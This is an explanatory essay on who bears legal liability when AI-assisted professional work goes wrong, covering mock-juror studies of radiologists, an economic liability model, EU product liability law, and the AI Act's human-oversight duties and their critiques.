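A radiologist misses a bleed on a CT scan of a stroke patient's brain, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage. An AI tool that analyzed the same scan may also have missed the bleed, or it may have flagged the bleed and the radiologist disagreed. The patient could seek compensation from the radiologist, from the hospital that employs her and bought the tool, or from the company that made the tool.

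### What mock jurors decided

In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment in which members of the public read about a case like this one and judged whether the radiologist was liable. In a second case, the radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest and the patient died. The researchers randomly varied what each of the more than 1,300 participants was told about AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed.

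| What people read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, plus its false omission rate | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The false omission rate is the share of an AI's all-clears that are wrong. The gap between the top two rows could easily be chance, since fewer than 300 people read each version, but the jump when the AI had found the bleed is much too large to be chance.

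Jurors had some reason to be harsher in that version. The AI's success suggests that the bleed was visible, and the radiologist had dismissed a warning about it. But jurors at a trial see only the warning that turned out to be right. If most of a tool's warnings are false alarms, a careful radiologist has to dismiss many of them and will eventually dismiss a correct one. Bernstein thinks people often assume that AI "gets everything perfect" and have more sympathy for the radiologist once they learn that it doesn't. When the AI missed the bleed too, its error rate may have helped her for another reason. If the tool seldom misses a bleed, this one was probably hard to see.

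Reading a summary online differs from sitting through a trial, and most malpractice cases settle before reaching a jury. But lawyers base settlements on what they expect a jury to do, so jurors' attitudes can still affect how much compensation a patient receives.

### Pressure to agree with the AI

A radiologist who knows about these results has a reason to agree with the AI even when she thinks it is wrong. If she accepts a false alarm, the patient has an unnecessary scan and probably nobody sues, whereas most jurors may side against her if she rejects a correct warning. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Patients then go through the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests, which everyone pays for. A radiologist's review also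 adds little if she always accepts the AI's warnings.

The same team tested a possible remedy in a study published in March 2026. They told 282 mock jurors that the AI had correctly flagged the scan but the radiologist had still found no bleed. In one version she read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and in the other she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75 per cent of jurors thought she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan once, compared with 53 per cent when she read it twice.

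The second figure is close to the 56 per cent in the earlier study when nobody mentioned AI, so an independent first reading may remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. Jurors seem to have given the radiologist credit for forming her own opinion, even though she missed the bleed on both readings. Reading every scan twice takes time, and AJMC (2026) notes that the study doesn't show whether it would protect her when the AI also misses the bleed.

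### Negligence and the standard of care

To win a negligence claim in the United States or Germany, the patient generally has to prove that the radiologist owed a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Causation could be hard to prove if the stroke would have damaged the brain anyway. American juries usually choose between experts hired by each side, while German courts appoint independent experts, whose opinions often decide the case.

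Professionals do not automatically meet the standard of care by following an AI, or breach it by overriding one. Some legal scholars worried that negligence law would discourage doctors from following AI advice that departs from usual practice, because courts tend to favour established treatment. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this concern on 2,000 adults in the United States. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment there and extended it to Germany.

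Each participant read about a cancer patient who was harmed after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| AI recommended | Doctor gave | US public | German public | German doctors |
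|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose | Different dose | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Different dose | Different dose | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Different dose | Standard dose | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups (two samples of the public and one of German doctors) thought it more reasonable to accept its advice than to reject it. When it recommended a different dose, they rated accepting and rejecting as about equally reasonable. Both public samples also rated a doctor's decision to give the standard dose as less reasonable if she had overruled the AI to do so. The German doctors' ratings showed no clear difference between those two cases.

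So following the AI never clearly counted against a doctor, and sometimes it helped. But the average rating was above the midpoint in every row, so a lower rating doesn't mean most people would have found the doctor negligent. Tacconelli and colleagues also excluded almost half of the American participants under rules set beforehand. They ran the surveys in 2023 and 2024, so attitudes may have changed since.

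The standard of care can change as AI becomes common, because it depends partly on the knowledge and resources available to doctors. If few hospitals have a tool that detects bleeds, a radiologist who works without one isn't careless. Once most hospitals have it, a patient's lawyer could argue that a competent radiologist would have used it, or would have asked a colleague to look at the scan before overruling the tool. Courts might also come to expect radiologists to find whatever the best tools find. That would be unfair to a radiologist whose hospital hasn't bought those tools, though the patient might then have a good case against the hospital.

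### What professional bodies require

Professional bodies mostly say that using AI does not change a professional's responsibility. Hill Dickinson's *Professional negligence* (2026), an English law firm's guide, describes a new standard on responsible AI use from RICS, the professional body for surveyors. Like recent publications from the Law Society and the Civil Justice Council, the standard emphasises that professionals are fully responsible for the accuracy of their work, whether or not AI helped to prepare it. Such bodies also expect professionals to understand their tools' limits and to have safeguards against errors.

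By that standard, the surveyor who signed the sentence about the 2016 roof can't defend herself by saying an LLM wrote it. English courts and tribunals take a similar view. In *Elden v Revenue and Customs Commissioners* (2026), a tax tribunal imposed stricter verification requirements after it received inaccurate case summaries that AI had clearly prepared. A client who loses money because a professional failed to check AI output may also have a negligence claim.

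These rules settle what the professional must do. They leave open whether her employer or the tool's maker should also pay.

### Should the professional answer?

The radiologist had the patient's scan in front of her and could have looked again. Her job is to find what is wrong on scans, and she or her employer normally has malpractice insurance that can compensate the patient. Making her answer for mistakes also gives her a reason to read the AI's results before approving them. A surveyor or lawyer who works alone has usually chosen the AI tool as well, although a hospital radiologist probably hasn't.

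The main objection is that the radiologist may become Elish's moral crumple zone. *Human, All Too Human?* (2021), a review of AI in medical imaging, warns that radiologists could be ultimately responsible for validating something they cannot understand. A natural reply is that accepting a professional role means accepting its duties. Radiologists looked for blood on scans long before AI, and they don't need to understand a neural network to do it.

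That reply is convincing if she had enough time. But if the hospital doubles the number of scans she must read because the tool is supposed to save time, the terms on which she accepted the role have changed. The reply is also less convincing for an AI that predicts a patient's risk from hundreds of measurements, because she may have no independent way to check the result. Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible. In a survey by the European Society of Radiology, cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a harmful AI result, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

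People can also feel responsible for outcomes they could not have prevented. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible responses, and the researchers randomly varied whether a support system offered all six or only four, two or one. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever people chose. People with only one option felt less responsible for a crash than those with more. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six, and the number of options did not change how responsible people thought the developer was.

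Faas and colleagues measured how responsible the supervisors felt, and other people might have judged them differently. The participants were also novices, and no real drone crashed. Still, it seems an employer could give staff very little control without making them feel any less responsible. For example, a radiologist with an override button but no time to use it might blame herself for a mistake that was mostly the hospital's fault.

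### The employer, the developer, or all of them

A hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads, which AI tool she uses and whether she reads each scan before or after the AI. It can also compare the tool's results with later diagnoses across thousands of patients, while she sees only her own cases. These are good reasons for the hospital to pay when AI-assisted work goes wrong, as employers often do already. One objection is that a radiologist who never pays has less reason to be careful, although she could still lose her job, licence or reputation. A hospital that has to pay for harm whenever its staff wrongly disagree with the AI might also order them to stop disagreeing. Self-employed professionals have no employer to share the cost.

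The developer is better placed to know how often the tool fails and on what kinds of scan, and one improvement can protect patients in every hospital that uses it. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, compares AI to a phone charger that explodes, for which "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages". But an exploding charger is defective, whereas even an excellent detection tool will miss some bleeds. A developer that had to pay for every miss might withdraw a tool that finds more bleeds than it misses, or charge more than smaller hospitals can afford. The developer also can't control whether a hospital gives its staff enough time to review the results.

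The reason to share the loss is that each party could have prevented part of it, but the shares are hard to decide. A court would have to compare the radiologist's thirty-second look at the scan with the hospital's staffing and the developer's choice of training data, and the patient might wait years for the answer. One solution is to let the patient collect the full amount from any liable party and have the liable parties divide the cost among themselves. This protects the patient if one of them cannot pay. The final shares still have to be decided, and they matter because they affect how careful each party is next time.

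### When making the user pay leads to checking

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses an economic model to compare making the user pay when things go wrong with making the developer pay. The developer can spend money to make its AI more reliable, but its customers can't see how much it has spent. The user is an expert, such as a doctor, who decides whether to buy the AI, whether to check its answer and whether to take a safe or a risky course. For a radiologist, the safe course might be to keep the patient in for more tests and the risky one to send her home.

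In the model, a reliable answer is always right, while a hallucination is right half the time by luck. If a share ρ of answers is reliable, the AI is right (1 + ρ)/2 of the time. Checking takes effort and exposes only a fraction m of hallucinations, but it never flags a reliable answer.

Suppose the AI gives the all-clear, but the patient still has a bleed with probability P. Sending the patient home has a benefit V. If there is a bleed, the patient suffers harm H and the radiologist's reputation suffers damage d. Sending the patient home without checking is worth V − P(H + d) to the radiologist if she has to pay for the harm, and V − Pd if the developer has to pay. She has less to lose when the developer pays, so she has less reason to check.

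The developer has the opposite incentives. Customers won't pay more for reliability improvements they can't see, so a developer spends nothing on them unless it is liable. Liability gives it a reason to spend, because greater reliability reduces the compensation it expects to pay.

De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the user liable can give a better overall result only if it leads her to check the AI's output. If checking is too burdensome or the AI is already very reliable, she won't check even when she is liable, and the developer has no reason to improve the tool. In the model, user liability isn't needed to discourage reckless decisions, because a liable developer that expects reckless use can set the price so high that nobody buys the tool.

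This example applies invented values from one of their graphs to the radiologist's case. Of 1,000 patients, 300 have a bleed. Sending a patient home is worth 4 units. A missed bleed does 20 units of harm and 4 units of damage to the radiologist's reputation. A check takes 0.2 units and exposes 80 per cent of hallucinations.

If the tool is right 80 per cent of the time, it gives 620 all-clears, of which 60 are wrong. When the radiologist is liable, she checks them before accepting them, because checking is worth 1,428 units to her and accepting them all unchecked is worth 1,040. When the developer is liable, she accepts them unchecked, because that is worth 2,240 units to her and checking is worth 1,668. But the developer then improves the tool. The net benefit in the table counts everyone's gains and losses, including what the developer spends.

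| Tool right at first | Who pays for harm | Radiologist checks all-clears | Tool right in the end | Patients with a bleed sent home | Healthy patients kept in | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Radiologist | Yes | 80% | 12 | 252 | 1,428 |
| 80% | Developer | No | 86% | 42 | 99 | 1,380 |
| 90% | Radiologist | Yes | 90% | 6 | 126 | 2,044 |
| 90% | Developer | No | 95% | 16 | 38 | 2,189 |

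In the model, making the radiologist pay is slightly better with the weaker tool, while making the developer pay is better with the stronger one, even though ten more patients with a bleed go home. Developer liability still comes out ahead there because more healthy patients avoid a needless stay and the radiologist is spared the work of checking. A patient worried about a stroke might reasonably prefer that the radiologist be liable. Once the tool's initial accuracy reaches about 95 per cent, however, even a liable radiologist stops checking.

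The result also depends on how common bleeds are. With these values, if fewer than one patient in six had a bleed, the radiologist would send patients home even without an AI, and no rule about who pays would make her check an all-clear. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the developer pay is always better in such cases.

They also consider making the user pay unless she has checked, in which case the developer pays. This rule encourages checking, sometimes more than is worthwhile, and requires her to prove that she checked. Part of this would be easier to prove if a hospital recorded her reading before she saw the AI's. But a developer that expects users to catch its errors has less reason to prevent them. If the user and the developer share the cost, a larger share for the user gives her more reason to check and the developer less reason to improve the tool.

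The model assumes that users know how reliable the AI is likely to be and respond sensibly to the risk of paying. Automation bias is a reason to doubt this, since a radiologist who trusts the tool too much sees no need to check it, whoever has to pay. Lawyers also kept citing invented cases after courts began to fine them for it. Reputation can also give users a reason to check. A doctor who greatly fears harming a patient may check the tool even when the developer pays, so there is less to gain from making her liable.

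If the tool's accuracy were public, the developer could charge more for a better one. In the model, making the user pay would then lead the user to check carefully and the developer to invest the right amount. This is a good reason to require developers to publish their error rates. Being given error rates also made Bernstein's jurors more sympathetic to the radiologist.

### Product liability in the European Union

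European law will soon make it easier for some patients to claim compensation from the developer. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software, including AI, as a product, and allows a person injured by a defective product to claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving fault. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026.

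The patient would still have to prove that the tool was defective and that the defect caused her injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed bleed doesn't prove a defect, since nobody can expect a tool to find every bleed. But if a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, its failure to do so is relevant to whether it is defective. If the AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist overruled it, there is probably no defect. The patient therefore has her best claim against the developer when the AI missed the bleed too, which is also when the mock jurors were more lenient towards the radiologist.

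Proving a defect in a neural network would be difficult, so the directive lets a court order the developer to disclose evidence and requires the court to presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court must also presume a defect, or a causal link, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions, and can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

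Developers can't reduce what they owe the patient by pointing out that the radiologist was also careless. If several companies in the supply chain are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. No contract can limit her rights under the directive, so a disclaimer the hospital accepted when it bought the tool doesn't bind her.

The new rules won't cover all patients at once. Tools already on the market remain under the old law, so Eversheds Sutherland, in *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), expects the two regimes to run side by side for a time. A substantial change or update may bring an older tool under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. A patient generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until her country has put it into national law. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so for this directive, and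 ten other countries had published drafts. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's bill had not reached parliament five days before the deadline.

The directive is also much less useful outside medicine. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, and the resulting costs. It doesn't cover money lost by acting on bad advice. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points this out with the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. The buyer who pays for a new roof after a surveyor's false report would probably have no claim under the directive, and neither would a government that pays a consultancy for a flawed report.

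### The withdrawn AI liability proposal

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that might have filled part of that gap. According to De Chiara and colleagues, it would have presumed that AI operators were at fault for a broad range of damage. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify European law. Claims outside the product rules therefore mostly depend on each country's own law, as Micallef Grimaud explains in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026).

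In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules, and her side argued for less regulation. She is right that companies need time to adapt to rules that have not all taken effect. But the AI Act mainly sets out how companies should reduce risks in advance, and a patient with brain damage or a client with a worthless report still needs a way to recover the loss.

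### Contracts, insurance and claims against developers

Outside the European product rules, AI vendors can often leave the risk with their customers. Michael Steep, who runs a technology programme at Stanford, writes in *Unlimited Liability* that vendors normally disclaim liability for errors, and businesses accept the risk by using the product. As of early 2026, he says, anyone suing a vendor over a wrong answer generally had to prove negligence, misrepresentation or a specific duty of care. He argues that professionals therefore take on liability for errors they may not be equipped to detect.

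A patient or client may find it hard to prove any of these. She usually has no contract with the developer, and a hospital that has one may have accepted terms that require it to verify every result. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2025), a review of the law and ethics, adds that AI systems are opaque, which makes it harder to establish what caused an error. In the United States, it is also unclear whether Section 230, which protects online platforms from liability for what other people post, would protect a company whose LLM invents something. The invented text draws on material that other people wrote, but the company's own system produced it.

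Some sellers accept part of the risk. Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over what its AI tools produce. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit the seller to preventing errors it would otherwise have to pay for. But as Steep points out, Microsoft's promise covers only one kind of harm. It wouldn't help a hospital whose radiologist missed a bleed or a law firm that filed an invented case.

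If a radiologist's insurance policy excludes mistakes made with AI, a patient may win in court and still receive little. Hospitals and large firms can ask about such exclusions before they buy a tool, and may be able to negotiate a promise of compensation from the seller. A surveyor who works alone will probably have to accept the standard terms, so she has more reason to ask her insurer what it covers before she signs a report an LLM drafted.

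## The legal duty of human oversight in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is meant to prevent harm, partly by requiring human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 mostly concerns the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and Article 26 concerns the deployer, the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital or a bank. Neither article puts a duty on the person overseeing the system, although a doctor or lawyer still has her ordinary professional duties.

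### What Article 14 requires of providers

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The amount of oversight should match the risks, the setting and how independently the system acts. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

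The provider must also enable the overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples in the table involve a hypothetical radiologist whose hospital uses a tool that detects brain bleeds.

| Paragraph 4 | What overseers must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions | She knows the tool is poor at finding small bleeds, and notices if it stops flagging anything |
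| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that people tend to accept an all-clear without looking closely |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 80 means a probable bleed or a large one |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can report a bleed that the tool missed |
| (e) | Interrupt the system so that it stops safely | She can switch the tool off without losing the scans |

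Point (b) requires less than the others. A provider has to help overseers stay aware that they may rely too much on the system, but does not have to show that they avoid doing so.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Separate checks are important because a second reviewer who assumes that the first one checked adds very little, as the Illinois law firm with several reviewers found. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This exception may remove the second check where people need it most, since a false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

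### What Article 26 requires of deployers

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A hospital would probably fail this test if it made a trainee the overseer but let only her manager overrule the tool. It might also fail if it gave a qualified radiologist no time to look at the scans, since time is arguably part of the necessary support. However, neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases, and deployers remain free to organise their own staff.

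Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the logs record each decision, they could show that a reviewer approved 400 recommendations in an hour, which would be good evidence that the hospital was not overseeing the system in practice.

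These duties give some protection against Elish's moral crumple zone, because an employer can't comply just by naming someone to take the blame. Negligence and product liability law still determine who compensates a patient.

### Which systems count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk in two ways under the European Commission's *Article 6*. The first applies to AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Many medical devices fall into this group, and the bleed detector probably would too.

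The second covers the uses listed in Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, which reproduces that part of the law. The list spans eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. It includes systems for filtering job applications, scoring people's creditworthiness, deciding who is eligible for welfare benefits and prioritizing emergency patients.

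Most everyday drafting tools are not high-risk because the list covers only particular uses, and writing a surveyor's report, a consultant's slides or a program is not among them. The entry on justice covers tools that help judges research and apply the law, but not tools that help a lawyer argue for a client. Articles 14 and 26 would therefore not normally apply to a European lawyer who relied on ChatGPT as Steven Schwartz did. They would also not normally apply to a consultancy that used a chatbot to complete its footnotes, as Deloitte did, even if its report was about a high-risk system for penalising jobseekers.

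A system with a listed use can also be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk and either performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work. The law firm Freshfields gives turning unstructured information into structured data as an example of a narrow task. The exemption never covers systems that profile people. A provider that relies on it must document its reasons and register the system.

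Adding a human reviewer does not by itself move a system out of the high-risk category, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which a reviewer does not change. Without this rule, a company could sell software that rejects job applicants and avoid the AI Act's requirements by telling customers to have someone click "confirm".

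Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a general-purpose chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted them. Read literally, this could make some popular assistants high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

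A company can also become a provider without developing anything. If a recruitment agency sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants, the agency may take on the provider's duties, including those in Article 14. It would then have to ensure that people can oversee a model it did not build and may not understand.

### How the Omnibus postponed the duties

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026. Six days before that, an amending regulation known as the Omnibus came into force and moved the date to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review warns organisations not to treat the delay as a general pause, because other parts of the Act already apply.

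Under the regulation, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private recruiter could keep using an old tool without the new oversight duties, though few AI products go many years without a major update.

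For many regulated products, the Commission can also limit specific requirements, including Article 14, where product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until August 2027 to decide which requirements to limit, so hospitals don't yet know exactly what the Act will require for every device.

The Omnibus also rewrote Article 4, the duty in the Act that comes closest to covering the surveyor's report-writing tool. Providers and deployers of any AI system must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The surveyor's firm would have to take some steps to help her learn about the tool, but would not have to ensure that she can recognise an invented date.

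### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an older EU law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person has explicitly consented. The obvious way to avoid Article 22 is to have an employee make the final decision, even if she always follows the computer's recommendation.

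The EU Court of Justice made this harder in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied her score wanted to know how the agency had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise applicants would have little protection, because the lender usually can't explain a score that another company calculated.

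The court did not specify how much reliance is too much. A loan officer who follows a very accurate score in 98 cases out of 100 may have good reasons to do so and show no automation bias. But the score still largely determines who gets a loan, so the court would probably treat it as the decision. The court's test is how much influence the score has, so a lender can't pass it simply by showing that the score is reliable.

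### The case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what they require, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable, because a government can answer any criticism by pointing out that a human has the final say. Agencies and vendors then avoid responsibility for a bad system, while the front-line official who uses it can be blamed.

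Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. For example, if software wrongly recommends penalizing thousands of people by cutting their welfare benefits, asking each caseworker to watch for errors does not make the software fit for use, and may delay the decision to withdraw it.

The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable data and meet accuracy requirements, and Article 14 is particularly meant for risks that remain after that. This answers part of Green's objection, because a provider can't legally make up for bad data by adding a reviewer. His demand for evidence is harder to answer. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", and a strict regulator could take this to mean that someone must have tested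 whether they catch errors. But neither article expressly requires such a test.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) make a narrower criticism in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. They argue that an awareness requirement aimed at providers doesn't adequately address two causes of automation bias: the system's design and the circumstances in which people use it. A provider can warn the radiologist about automation bias but can't give her more time per scan. An authority would also struggle to prove that an overseer was insufficiently aware, since a wrong decision alone doesn't show it. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to draw on research into how people work with AI.

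Article 26 partly fills this gap by making the deployer responsible for training and support. Training may not be enough, however. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had all taken a course on using LLMs, but wrong advice still misled them.

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. When the AI was more accurate than the person, adding the person tended to lower accuracy. This weakens the case for a rule that puts a human in the loop to make a good system safer.

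However, combinations of people and AI did better than either alone when the person was the more accurate of the two, perhaps because such people were better at knowing when to trust the AI. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. A person and an LLM may therefore work better together when drafting a report than when deciding whether to accept a diagnosis.

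Defenders of oversight can also object that beating the better of the person or the AI working alone is a demanding standard, and that people with AI did on average outperform people without it. Employers often don't know in advance which of the two is better, or find that the answer changes from case to case. The experiments mostly measured average accuracy, but the law is also meant to prevent rare disasters and unfair treatment. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still be worth having if she prevents a fatal error. That argument needs evidence that reviewers do prevent such errors.

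*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle position. It accepts that oversight can easily fail, and that bad arrangements make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. It proposes judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. To reduce harm, a reviewer needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. These requirements are much like the two conditions for moral responsibility.

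### What a thousand checks achieve

An example with invented numbers shows why adding a reviewer can help a great deal with one tool and hardly at all with another. Suppose an LLM produces 1,000 documents and 5 per cent of them contain a serious error. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each document and catches 80 per cent of the errors needs 100 hours, finds 40 of the 50 errors and misses ten.

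Suppose a better model makes errors in only 1 per cent of documents. If she stays equally alert, she catches eight of the ten errors and misses two. But she now reads about 100 documents for every error, and her attention may fall. If she catches only 40 per cent, she misses six.

Reviewers also introduce errors. If a reviewer wrongly changes 0.5 per cent of the correct documents, she adds about five errors each time.

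| | Errors before review | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Errors after review | Hours of review | Hours per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 50 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 100 | 2.5 |
| Better model, same attention | 10 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 100 | 12.5 |
| Better model, less attention | 10 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 100 | 25 |

With the first model, review removes most of the errors. With the better model and a less attentive reviewer, the firm pays for 100 hours of review and ends up with slightly more errors than it would have had without it. On these assumptions, her review adds more errors than it removes when fewer than about 1.2 per cent of the documents contain an error. This is one way a person could make an accurate AI's results worse, which often happened in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues collected.

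The example treats all errors as equally bad. If the errors she catches could ruin a client and the ones she adds are clumsy corrections, the review is still worthwhile. The example also assumes that her attention falls, but a conscientious reviewer might not get careless. If she did, her employer would have trouble noticing, because she would report fewer errors anyway as the model improved.

A second reviewer would probably miss many of the same errors as the first, because some errors are harder for everyone to see. If each reviewer independently caught 80 per cent of the first model's 50 errors, only two would get past both, but in practice the number would probably be higher. Using two reviewers would take 200 hours.

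### Making the firm answer for the whole process

Some financial regulators think human oversight of individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, attributes this view to executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. They think a financial firm should instead assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process in which it uses AI, as it would have done before the technology arrived.

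Suppose a bank uses an LLM to draft replies to customers' complaints. Usually, an employee reads each reply and is responsible for it. A person responsible for the whole process also has to decide which model to use, how to test it, how many replies each employee can reasonably read and when to stop using the model. In the example of the 1,000 documents, the reviewer could not change the model's error rate or her own workload, but the person in charge of the process could.

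But a senior manager may know very little about the process she is responsible for. The chief constable of West Midlands Police, for example, wrongly told MPs that his force did not use AI. Making a manager responsible also does little for a customer who gets one of the few wrong replies, unless the bank gives him an easy way to complain and have a person look at his case. And some outputs are too dangerous to release before a person has read them, however good the process is on average.

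Gaube and colleagues combine the two approaches by dividing oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects a mistake in one patient's report. In systemic oversight, developers review results across many patients and retrain the system if its accuracy falls. In compliance oversight, someone such as a hospital's compliance officer enforces legal and contractual requirements.

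Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a financial institution meets its duty to monitor a high-risk system by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law. It must still assign competent people to oversee the system, so a well-organised process cannot replace human oversight.

### Designs that help reviewers find errors

One way for a deployer that has to provide oversight to make it more useful is to have reviewers form their own judgement before they see the AI's. The surveyor could write down the age and condition of the roof from her inspection, then compare her notes with the draft. She would be much more likely to notice that the draft describes a renewal she knows nothing about. If she read the draft first, the invented date might seem familiar.

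The evidence for this design is mixed. The dermatology doctors answered each question before seeing the AI's response, but still often gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they saw its opinion first or second. Reviewing a case before seeing the AI's output also takes time, so it makes most sense when an error would be serious and the reviewer can form a view without the AI.

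Employers can also plant known errors among the documents and count how many the reviewers find. This helps an employer tell whether a reviewer who reports no errors has stopped paying attention or had nothing to find. If an employer adds 20 faulty documents to the 1,000 and the reviewer catches eight, she is probably missing many real errors too. The estimate would be rough, since her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 64 per cent. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, and someone must remove them before the documents go out.

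The medical trials show that planted errors can measure how well people review AI advice, but not that planting them makes anyone more careful. It might, because reviewers who know there are errors to find have a reason to keep looking. But they could also come to resent the tests, or learn to spot planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

A third option is to direct reviewers to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Doctors in the follow-up to the Pakistani trial did better with cues that included a traffic light for each recommendation. Suppose a similar warning system flagged 200 of the 1,000 documents, and these contained seven of the better model's ten errors. A reviewer who read only those 200 and caught 80 per cent of their errors would find between five and six in 20 hours, while the tired reviewer found four in 100 hours. But the three errors in the other 800 documents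 would go out unread, and a warning system with the same weaknesses as the model would do much worse.

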